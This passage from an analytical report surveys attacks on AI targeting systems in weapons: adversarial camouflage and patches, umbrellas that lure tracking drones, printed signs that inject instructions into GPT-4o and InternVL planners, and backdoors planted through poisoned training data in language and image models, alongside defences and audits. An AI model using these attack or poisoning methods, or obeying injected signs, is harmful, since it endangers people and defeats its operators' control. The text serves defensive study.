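Clothing has achieved higher success rates. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed a pattern that hid a person from the detector it was made for in 93 per cent of digital tests, and from seven other detectors in 40 to 96 per cent. A version made for a different detector hid the person from other detectors less often, in 14 to 79 per cent of tests. The researchers also printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers, filmed the wearer from a drone, and reported that it still worked as the pose, angle and distance changed. But they trained it only on views from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, and a drone diving on someone would film them from a much steeper angle.

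Many other physical tests are even further from combat conditions. The patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars. Many of these designs are garish, so soldiers might notice one on their own equipment. The patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) may be harder to notice because they resemble ordinary military camouflage, and they still make people harder for software to detect.

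### An umbrella that draws drones closer

An attacker can sometimes control a drone's movements without changing how its software labels objects. Many consumer drones can follow a person at a fixed distance. The software draws a box around the person, and if the box shrinks, the drone flies closer to restore the box's size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes umbrellas printed with a pattern that makes the tracking software lock on to a small part of the umbrella, so the box shrinks and the drone approaches.

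The researchers tested one umbrella on three commercial drones without knowing what software the drones used, and flew each drone ten times. A DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in 60 per cent of flights and within 6 metres in 30 per cent, but never crashed. Of two lighter drones, which follow people from about 2 metres, one crashed in 60 per cent of flights and the other in 80 per cent. The other umbrellas, designed for different tracking models, did not work on the commercial drones.

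This is better evidence of control than most of the printed-pattern experiments provide, since real drones flew where the attacker wanted. However, the umbrella pulls the drone towards whoever is holding it, which is useful for catching a surveillance drone with a net but not for sending an armed one back to its owners. The pattern also worked best at under 20 metres.

### Written signs

Some newer drones and robots use models that take in both images and text and can plan in words. An operator can ask such a model to find a red sports car or choose a safe place to land. The model can also read any writing in view and may treat a sign as an instruction.

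Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for sign wording and colours that would mislead OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL. In one test, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. A sign on the crowded roof led GPT-4o to choose it in 73 per cent of cases and InternVL in 66 per cent. Without a sign, GPT-4o never made that mistake, and InternVL made it in about 16 per cent of cases.

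Another test came closer to the kind of error that would turn a weapon on the wrong people. The researchers asked a drone's tracking system to find a Santa Cruz police patrol car. When they digitally added the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to a civilian car, the model identified it as the police car. Attacks of this kind succeeded in about 92 per cent of cases on both GPT-4o and InternVL. On images that the researchers had not used to design the attack, the rate was 91 per cent for GPT-4o and 67 per cent for InternVL. The attacker could choose the error, and the method was far more reliable than the patterns used in the shop experiment. However, the attacker had to know how the operator had described the target, and with poorly chosen words the attack never worked on GPT-4o.

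The team also printed signs for a small robot car that should have stopped behind an obstacle. Signs reading "PROCEED ONWARD" or similar made the car drive on in 88 to 93 per cent of cases when GPT-4o controlled it, and in 42 to 54 per cent when InternVL did. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision but still gave the sign as a reason to go ahead.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found lower success rates for notes left in a robot's workspace. Over 5,670 trials, the notes worked on GPT-4o 27.0 per cent of the time, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4 per cent and on the Chinese model Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0 per cent. All three models often mentioned the note in their reasoning. They then followed it at different rates, from 77 per cent for GPT-4o to 21 per cent for Qwen. Three simple defences, one of which masks text in the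 image, reduced the attacks' success by 75 to 100 per cent.

Ignoring all text is also dangerous. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving model drove past a "Road Closed" sign that it should have obeyed. A weapon that ignored every marking might also ignore the emblem on an ambulance. The paper's defence compares the text with the rest of the scene. When a misleading sign directed a drone to land where there were people, the software detected them and chose another site.

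These results have little bearing on most weapons in use today. An ordinary object detector, like the one the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently carried, cannot follow written instructions. None of the experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and newer models may be harder to mislead. But if producers start describing targets to weapons in words, an enemy who learns those words could write them on something else.

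### RAND's case against the threat

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American military systems than academic research implies. They designed printed patterns to fool three detectors, using full knowledge of how each one worked. In digital tests, the patterns reduced detection to nearly zero. In the field test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer make them out. They estimate that an attacker would need patterns at least as large as football fields to fool aircraft watching from much farther away.

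The report also argues that even if a pattern hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames, good software could still track it, because at 30 frames a second the detector would find it every 3.3 seconds on average. An army can also hide things more cheaply, using methods that don't depend on the enemy's model.

Later work mostly supports RAND's findings on printed patterns. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the patterns' effectiveness starts to drop sharply at about the altitude where the Jeep's patterns failed. In the umbrella experiment, a pattern misled commercial drones in real flight without its designers knowing the drones' software, but only at distances where RAND's patterns also worked. Signs are a stronger exception, because large plain letters remain legible at distances where fine patterns blur.

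RAND deliberately left deception with false targets for later research, but its timing argument can favour the attacker here. Hiding a vehicle has to work in almost every frame, while a false target might need to work only once if the weapon commits to an attack after a single detection. A pattern that produced a false "tank" in just 1 per cent of frames would then trigger an attack after about 3.3 seconds on average. Designers can prevent this by requiring the label to persist. However, both calculations treat frames as independent, when consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will often work in the next.

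Other critics think an enemy would choose ordinary cyber-attacks instead. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that these are often more practical, provided the attacker can get access to the AI system, and that attacks developed in academic research may fail in real conditions. For example, an intruder who can edit the target list does not need a printed pattern to mislead the software. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the U.S. Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks of this kind.

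### How partial successes multiply

A few invented figures show why a high success rate in a laboratory can shrink to a low one in the field. Suppose a pattern works 60 per cent of the time in good conditions. Half of those successes survive a change of viewing angle, and 20 per cent of the remainder also get past a second sensor. The overall rate is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.06

or 6 per cent. If the 60 per cent refers to hiding an object, a chosen error would be rarer still. In the shop experiment, chosen errors were about one-seventh as common as successful hiding. Applying that ratio here brings the result to just under 1 per cent.

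Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured after the previous step has succeeded. Separate experiments usually measure each step on its own. If they found rates of 60, 50 and 20 per cent, the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent. It could reach 20 per cent if the same favourable conditions made all three steps succeed together.

Repetition also helps the attacker. With a 6 per cent chance of success each time, 20 independent attempts would give a 71 per cent chance of at least one success. Even a small chance per encounter may therefore be unacceptable for a weapon with a live warhead.

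### Training on attacked images

The most direct defence is to include attacks in the training data. Normally, training adjusts the model's weights *w* to make its average error *L* on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training instead minimises the error after the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over *w* the average of max *L*(*w*, *x* + *d*, *y*), with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e*

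A program attacks the current model, adds the successful attacks to the next round of training, and repeats the process. *PBCAT* (2025) develops a version of this method for attacks that use printed patches and clothing.

Retraining can restore a detector's performance when the defender knows the attack. In RAND's work on radar, adding corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots on radar, to simulated images of vehicles cut a detector's precision score from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56 per cent. An enemy can respond with something that was not in the training data, and the defender then has to notice the new attack before the software can improve.

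Two other defences that Zhang and colleagues tried had serious drawbacks. Shuffling an image's pixels in a secret order made attacks much less effective but reduced the classifier's normal accuracy by 20 per cent. Keeping spare models, in case an enemy stole the one in use, meant dividing the training data among them. Models each trained on a third of the data classified only 10 to 12 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all of it.

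Software can also check for suspicious behaviour, such as a tracking box that changes in a way no walking person would cause. One such check raised an alarm on 61 per cent of the original umbrella attacks. After Xie and colleagues redesigned the pattern to avoid it, the rate fell to 2.8 per cent. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it may therefore greatly overstate how well it works. A different check still caught 52 per cent of the redesigned attacks, but it also raised false alarms for 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas.

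### Combining sensors

A printed pattern that fools a camera will probably not fool radar, and it may not fool a thermal camera either. How much a second sensor protects a weapon depends on how the weapon combines the two results. Suppose a false target deceives the camera software 10 per cent of the time and the thermal software 5 per cent, independently. If the weapon attacks only when both detect a target, the deception works 0.5 per cent of the time. If one detection is enough, it works 14.5 per cent of the time, which makes the weapon easier to deceive than it would be with the camera alone.

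Requiring both sensors to agree makes the weapon miss more real targets. If each sensor's software recognises a genuine tank 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will recognise it only 81 per cent of the time. Armies may resist that loss, and a second sensor adds cost and weight to a cheap drone. The errors are also not always independent. A dummy tank that contains a heater, for example, can fool both sensors.

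Zhang and colleagues use a civilian accident to show how several sensors can fail at once. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Two of the three systems failed to identify her correctly. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep that record.

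### Electronic identification of friendly forces

Cameras and radar show what an object looks like, but an army can also equip its own vehicles to identify themselves. In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, one radio sends a coded request, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft or vehicle sends back a coded reply. Modern military systems encrypt the exchange, so an enemy without the key can't easily imitate a friend.

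A correct answer is good evidence that the object is friendly, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, and civilians don't carry one. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the British inquiry concluded that the jet's IFF had probably failed.

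A weapon should hold fire when it receives a friendly answer, but it should never treat silence as a reason to attack. If silence counted as hostile, an enemy could jam the answers and make the producer's own troops into targets. If a friendly answer can only block an attack, jamming removes a layer of protection but doesn't make anyone a target. An enemy who captures a working transponder could use it to protect their own vehicles, but that would only stop the weapon from attacking them, which is much less dangerous to the producer than an attack on its own troops.

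The drone and every truck it might meet would need a radio and secure keys. Each truck's reply is a radio signal that could reveal the truck's position. The computers that manage the keys can be attacked too, as Ukraine's reported hack of Russian drone-control software in 2024 suggests.

### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. Its researchers looked for defences that would work against broad classes of attack, not just one known pattern, and released public tools for testing them. These tools let teams compare defences under the same attacks, but a model that passes these tests may still fail in bad weather, dust or heavy jamming.

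The agency's newer programme tries to close that gap. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". RAND found the difficulty of making attacks work in the field somewhat reassuring, but DARPA treats the lack of field evidence as a reason to test. DARPA reports that the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is particularly concerned about enemies who combine several kinds of attack.

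SABER is to build a team of specialists who attack military AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the test systems include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team will include specialists in cyber-attacks and in physically deceiving sensors, and it has to consider effects on several sensors. DARPA also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how well secrecy protects machines more realistic than RAND's small classifier.

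## Tampering with software, parts and training data before use

An enemy who gets access to a weapon while companies are still building it can add a flaw of their choosing, whereas a printed pattern on the battlefield exploits mistakes that a recognition model would make anyway. The tampered weapon works normally until the moment the enemy has planned for, so the people who launch it have no reason to be suspicious.

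Many organisations handle a weapon's components before anyone launches it, and each is in a position to notice only some kinds of tampering:

| Stage | What an enemy could alter | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A chip, a radio or the firmware stored in it | Inspectors at the supplier or the producer |
| Software | The code, a borrowed component, or the tools that turn code into a finished program | Programmers who review each other's changes |
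| Model training | Images, their labels, or a ready-made model that developers start from | Staff who check the data and test the model |
| Updates | The server that distributes new software, or the files on it | The server's administrators, or an automatic check in the weapon |
| Field use | Target lists, maps and settings | Soldiers, and staff who monitor the army's network |

### Altered parts

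An enemy might plant an altered chip by bribing someone at a factory or selling counterfeits through a distributor. Most counterfeiters only want to sell cheap copies as the real thing, but a chip with a hidden function could arrive by the same route.

Inspectors can't find such a chip by checking that it works, because it does work. They have to examine its internal structure, which often destroys it, so they can check only a sample. If an enemy has altered a share *q* of the chips and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

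1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A random sample of 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip if the enemy altered one in a hundred, but only a 26 per cent chance if they altered one in a thousand. Inspectors must also be able to recognise the alteration.

Component tracing helps the producer respond when inspectors find a bad part. The producer records the maker, batch and version of every part and piece of third-party software in each weapon. If a chip turns out to be bad, these records show which other weapons contain chips from the same batch. The records can't expose a counterfeit by themselves, because a careful counterfeiter copies the label too.

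Official checks on suppliers have been patchy in the United States. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that counterfeit parts could make weapons vulnerable to cyber-attack, but the security tests GAO reviewed did not cover such parts. Contractors have to meet only the terms of their contracts, and in 2021 GAO found that some weapon contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them and that officials later added only vague ones. Setty (2026) reported in *GAO Says DOD Should Better Assess Contractors' Cyber Risk* that GAO found the Pentagon had not done enough to check whether its hundreds of thousands of contractors follow cybersecurity rules.

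### Hidden functions in software

A backdoor in ordinary software may need only a few lines of code. For example, a program might compare every incoming message with a secret 64-bit number and change its behaviour when the two match. Testers would have almost no chance of finding that number by trial and error.

Someone reading the code could spot this backdoor in minutes, which is why developers have colleagues review every change. But an attacker can disguise a backdoor as an honest mistake, such as a missing check on the length of a message, and later exploit it to take over the program. A reviewer who finds the mistake may fix it without suspecting anyone.

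Weapons also contain a lot of code that the producer's programmers didn't write. According to Pentagon reports cited by GAO, many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and share its vulnerabilities. An attacker can also corrupt the tools that turn source code into a finished program, so that they insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. To guard against this, two teams can build the program separately, on different machines, and check that the results are identical. Even software that engineers have mathematically proved correct can misbehave if it runs on an altered chip.

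Vignard cites Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin out of control. Stuxnet showed that hidden code can cause the kind of physical damage its developers intended, although wrecking a machine is easier than aiming a weapon.

### How a trained model hides a backdoor

A recognition model's behaviour depends on a huge number of weights, so a reviewer cannot find out what it classifies as a tank by reading its code. In 2017 Vignard wrote that such networks were too complex for anyone to trace why they had produced a particular output.

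Let *f* be the model, *x* an ordinary image with the correct label *y*, and *T*(*x*) the same image with a trigger added, such as a small mark. In a model with a backdoor,

*f*(*x*) = *y* for nearly all ordinary images, but *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*

where *t* is the label the attacker chose. Unlike the maker of an adversarial example, the attacker picks the pattern first, and the poisoned training data teaches the model to respond to it.

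Tests usually miss a backdoor because the test images don't contain its trigger. Suppose the trigger is a mark that appears by chance in one image in a million. A test with 10,000 images would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Even then, the trigger would cause only one wrong label, among about 500 other mistakes if the model is normally right 95 per cent of the time.

A backdoor can turn the weapon on its producer only if the trigger appears on or near the producer's own people or equipment. The enemy might have to put it there, which is as difficult as placing a printed pattern. They could avoid this by choosing a trigger that the producer's vehicles already carry, such as a unit marking. But testers would find that backdoor more easily, as long as they use many photographs of their own side's vehicles with current markings and investigate every case in which the model labels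 one as hostile.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a language model's training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

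The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean ones or 100,000.

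Further training on clean text can weaken these backdoors, as it slowly did in a related experiment where the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the safety training that developers normally carry out before releasing a model.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Even clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with several experiments on language models and one on image recognition, which is the closest of them to a weapon's software. For the image experiment, they took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4. Each had a white patch in the bottom right corner and the false label 7. The training set also included 2,000 correctly labelled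 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, without that patch.

Afterwards, the patch made the network read nearly every 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as a 7. It made the network read only 9.8 per cent of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, digits the researchers had never poisoned. When they repeated the training with 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 added, that rate rose to 60.5 per cent. Without the patch, the rate was at most 0.3 per cent.

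In the original training set, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could associate the label with either the digit's shape or the patch. The clean images had the same digits without the label 7, which left the patch as the explanation. When the researchers instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate fell to 6.2 per cent, so extra data alone did not cause the effect.

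The researchers found an even larger effect in Qwen3-8B, a Chinese language model. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the second copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

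Clarke and colleagues propose a simple formula for how much of the hidden behaviour the trigger brings out:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives about 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76 per cent, while adding the same number of completely unrelated ones leaves it at 3 per cent. The researchers chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, so the fact that 76 per cent is close to 72 per cent is weak evidence for the formula.

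A producer who tests each supplier's data separately could therefore approve a poisoned batch that becomes dangerous once mixed with another supplier's clean data. But clean data doesn't always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it weakened the poison, and in their own German experiment the attack needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones.

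### From language models to weapons

Backdoors probably work the same way in weapons, because a drone's object detector also learns from examples and can link a label to the wrong feature. The figure of 250 probably doesn't carry over, though, and planting a backdoor in a drone could take more images or fewer.

Attackers may have less access to a weapon's training data than to a language model's. Anyone can publish a web page that a language model's developers may later collect, but an army may take its pictures of tanks from its own drones or buy them from a contractor. An attacker would then need someone inside the army or the contractor. Souly and colleagues note that an enemy might infiltrate the contractors who supply data for fine-tuning. The digit experiment also needed far more poison than the attack on the largest language model. Its 500 poisoned images made up about 4 per cent of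 the final training set, which a supplier could contribute much more easily than an outsider.

The white patch used as the trigger was a digital mark in a fixed corner of every image, while a drone would see a painted trigger from changing heights and angles, through dust and in poor light. A small painted trigger would also blur at greater heights, as the printed patterns did in RAND's field test. A large, simple marking might work better, especially if the poisoned images showed it in many conditions.

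The experiments also differ in what the attacker wanted. Making a weapon's software output gibberish would only deny its operators the use of it, while redirecting the weapon requires making the software output a false label the attacker has chosen, as in the digit experiment.

Producers in wartime may retrain their models often with new footage. Work by Souly and colleagues suggests that this could gradually remove a backdoor, but results from Clarke and colleagues suggest that the new data could strengthen one. The effect in a weapon probably depends on how closely the new images resemble the poisoned ones and how many poisoned images remain in the data.

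### Controlling the training data and searching for backdoors

A producer can record where each image came from, limit who can change its label, and store a digital fingerprint of the file to detect later changes. Having two people label the same images separately can catch many false labels, unless both work for the attacker.

Spot checks help only if they are large. If an enemy hides 250 poisoned images among a million, staff who check 10,000 at random have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one, compared with 22 per cent if they check 1,000. They might still mistake a poisoned image's false label for an ordinary error, so they should look for other mislabelled images that have something in common with it, such as the same mark or the same contractor.

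Clarke and colleagues suggest that developers remove or standardise features that reveal the source of training data before they mix data from several sources. They have not tested this. For images, it might mean cropping out date stamps and logos, but that would not remove a trigger painted on the vehicles in the images.

After training, engineers can search the finished model for a backdoor. One method is to find, for each label, the smallest mark that makes the model give that label to many different images. If a tiny mark makes the model label almost anything a "tank", while every other label needs a much larger mark, the engineers have reason to suspect a backdoor. The search can raise false alarms, because small patterns can also fool models without backdoors. It may also miss a backdoor that responds to something other than a mark, such as a type of landscape. Engineers should run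 any such search on the final model, after it has been trained on all the suppliers' data.

### The breach of Russia's "1001" firmware

Users keep installing new software on a weapon after it enters service, which makes the server that distributes it a valuable target. In July 2025 unidentified hackers broke into the servers that distributed "1001", Russian firmware for converting consumer drones to military use. According to Tufts University, Russian developers released the first version in 2023 for the Chinese-made DJI Mavic 3. It removed restrictions in the standard software and turned off a signal that drone detectors used to find the aircraft. Later versions also resisted GPS spoofing, and by March 2025 Russians had installed the firmware on almost 200,000 drones, according to SC Media.

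The hackers displayed false messages on the terminals operators used to install the firmware, then disabled the system. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the developers told operators to disconnect their terminals as a precaution, but said that the firmware itself was not compromised and that the risk of malicious code was "extremely low".

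The attack's known effect was to interrupt the supply of firmware. But the false messages suggest that the hackers could send at least some content to the terminals. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity expert cited by SC Media, believed they had breached the server that sent the terminals their updates. Whether they could also have sent altered firmware depends on what the terminals checked before installing it. The developers had an obvious interest in reassuring users, but their account is more believable because hackers who had secretly planted a backdoor would have had little reason to announce the break-in.

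Hackers also claimed an attack that month on Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker. They said thousands of drones would not reach the front soon and staff had to set off the fire alarm to unlock the doors. The company acknowledged only an attempted attack and said it was working normally. The Record could not verify the hackers' claims. As far as public accounts show, both operations aimed at disruption, as did Ukraine's 2024 attack on Russian drone-control software. None of the accounts describes an attacker altering a weapon to strike its own side.

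### Signed software

A digital signature would let a terminal or a weapon reject altered firmware even if it came from the usual server. The producer's computer calculates a fingerprint of the new firmware and signs it with a private key. The device calculates the fingerprint of the firmware it receives and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. If an intruder has changed even one bit of the firmware, the check fails.

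A weapon that checks signatures holds only the public key, which an enemy can't use to create signatures, unlike the shared key that a drone holds for authentication tags. The producer can keep the private key on a computer with no network connection. An intruder who takes over the distribution server can then block updates but can't send altered ones that the weapon will accept.

The weapon should also reject any software version older than the one it has. Otherwise an enemy could reinstall an old version that is correctly signed but has a flaw the producer has since fixed. Producers need to sign recognition models, maps and target lists too, because changing any of these can redirect a weapon without altering its main program.

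A digital signature proves only who approved the software. If someone adds a backdoor before the producer signs the software, the weapon will accept the backdoor as genuine. A producer can make this harder by requiring two people from different teams to approve each release, and by signing only software that two teams have built separately with identical results.

### The U.S. Army's new command network

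A weapon in the field also receives data from the army's own computers. The U.S. Army is building a network called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which gives soldiers and commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. Anduril won the prototype contract, with partners including the data company Palantir. In a memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, said it should be treated as "very high risk".

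BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open all the system's applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran applications from other companies that had not passed the Army's security checks. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli wrote that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure", and warned that an enemy might gain lasting, undetectable access.

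Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that the problems had already been dealt with in normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing such weaknesses.

By August 2026 the network combined more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, including some for drone operations. Army officials cited in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) say every application now goes through code scans and technical reviews before soldiers can use it. The Army has also excluded companies that could not meet its security requirements. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

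These changes address much of what the memo criticised, although the evidence for them comes from the officials responsible for the network. Automatic monitoring is useful against an intruder who is exploring the system or copying data, but less so against a backdoor, because the application behaves normally until the backdoor is triggered. In a weapon, the attack might come only seconds after the order that triggers it.

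The Pentagon wants weapon systems to adopt "zero trust" by 2035, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Such a system checks every request, even one from a user or program already inside the network. A compromised application then can't automatically reach all the others, which it might have been able to do in the early prototype.

### What official testers found in real weapons

For a 2018 study, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed security tests carried out between 2012 and 2017 on American weapons in development. Using relatively simple tools, testers took control of systems and often went unnoticed. In one case they looked up a password on the internet, and in another they worked inside a system for several weeks without being noticed. One team did not try to hide and was still not detected.

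Operators often saw signs of an attack but didn't recognise them. When testers made one system restart, its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. On another system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators ignored it. Testers on a third system found that only one of 20 previously identified flaws had been corrected, and used the old flaws to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but had not applied it because of a contractor's error.

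GAO withheld the weapons' names, and developers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some officials also objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this, because an enemy may have months or years to prepare, while one test team had only 41 hours.

The tests provide little evidence about tampering at suppliers. In at least one case, the weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. A test of the finished weapon can reveal a weak password, but it is unlikely to find an altered chip or a backdoor with a secret trigger.

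DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, assessed whether 12 systems could survive enemy threats, including cyber-attacks. It judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems, or 30 per cent, had passed. The new rate of 50 per cent is higher, but it does not establish an improvement, because the office assesses different systems each year and 12 is a small sample. If the true pass rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would pass by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

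DOT&E now recommends security assessments of supply chains and of "software factories", where teams build and update military software. These assessments would cover some of what the earlier tests left out, but DOT&E may have fewer people to follow up its advice. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 have limited how widely and thoroughly the office can oversee weapons.

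Independent attack teams, often called red teams, are the main way to find out whether these precautions work together. In an earlier report, DOT&E said that relatively simple radio attacks had seriously disrupted missions during exercises in fiscal year 2023, and that the teams needed more resources to imitate advanced enemies. To test for supply-chain tampering, a producer could let a red team plant a harmless backdoor at a supplier, or add marked images to the training data, and see whether anyone finds them before delivery.

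### AI models that find software flaws

AI models can search code for flaws much faster than people can, which helps both the producer and an enemy. Vignard describes a 2016 DARPA contest in which programs had to find and repair flaws in their own software within seconds while looking for flaws in their opponents' software. The Pentagon later hired the team behind the winning program, Mayhem, to look for flaws in military code. AI models have improved greatly since then.

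The U.S. Army wants to use AI for defence. Its *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026) reports that a speaker at the June event urged engineers to use automation and AI to secure software more quickly. That states an aim but doesn't show that defenders are gaining an advantage. The Army already scans each NGC2 application before use, but it has not published figures comparing what the scans find with what an attacker using AI could find.

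The audits suggest that defenders often have more difficulty assessing and fixing flaws than finding them. In GAO's example, 19 of 20 known flaws remained uncorrected, and the NGC2 memo listed hundreds of possible flaws that staff still had to assess. Faster searches could lengthen such lists without speeding up repairs.

AI can erase a producer's lead over an enemy if it doesn't also speed up weapon updates, as these invented figures show. Suppose a producer takes 200 days to find a flaw and 90 days to update all its weapons with a fix. An enemy takes 300 days to find the same flaw and 30 days to prepare an attack. The producer finishes after 290 days, 40 days before the enemy is ready. Now suppose AI makes both sides ten times faster at everything except updating the weapons. The enemy is ready after 33 days, but the producer doesn't finish until day 110, so the weapons are exposed for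 77 days.

Before delivery, the producer has the advantage. Its engineers have the source code, which an enemy usually has to steal or reconstruct from the finished program, and they can fix flaws before there is a weapon to attack. AI that searches code for flaws is therefore likely to help defenders most during development, while attackers will probably gain most from using it on weapons that are already in service and slow to update. Searching code will not, however, reveal an altered chip or poisoned training images.

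A producer can shorten the 90-day delay by making weapons easier to update in the field. But if soldiers can install new software quickly and often, an enemy has more to gain by attacking the servers that supply it, so faster updates also require stricter control over who can sign them.

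## Capturing, reprogramming and copying weapons

Even if a weapon accepts only signed software, an enemy who captures it can replace its computer. Armies lose drones constantly, and jamming, faults and failed fuses leave some of them intact. An enemy may be able to repair these and fly them again. Even a drone that never flies again may hold keys that other weapons share, and its software may show what it is programmed to attack. The enemy can also test it to learn which signals it depends on and what it does when it loses them, and can copy it to build new weapons.

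Reuse and copying create different dangers. The enemy may soon be able to fly a repaired drone, and the producer's soldiers may mistake it for one of their own, but the enemy can reuse only the drones they find. Copying can take years, but a factory can then build as many drones as the enemy can afford. The enemy also chooses the software a copy runs, so the producer's keys and signatures can't control it. Only reuse counts as redirection, since the producer never made the copy.

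### Iran's capture of the RQ-170

The RQ-170 Sentinel is an American surveillance drone designed to be hard to detect on radar. In early December 2011 the CIA lost one, and Iranian forces recovered it near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran. Iranian state television showed the drone largely intact, with a dent in the left wing and anti-American banners hiding the undercarriage.

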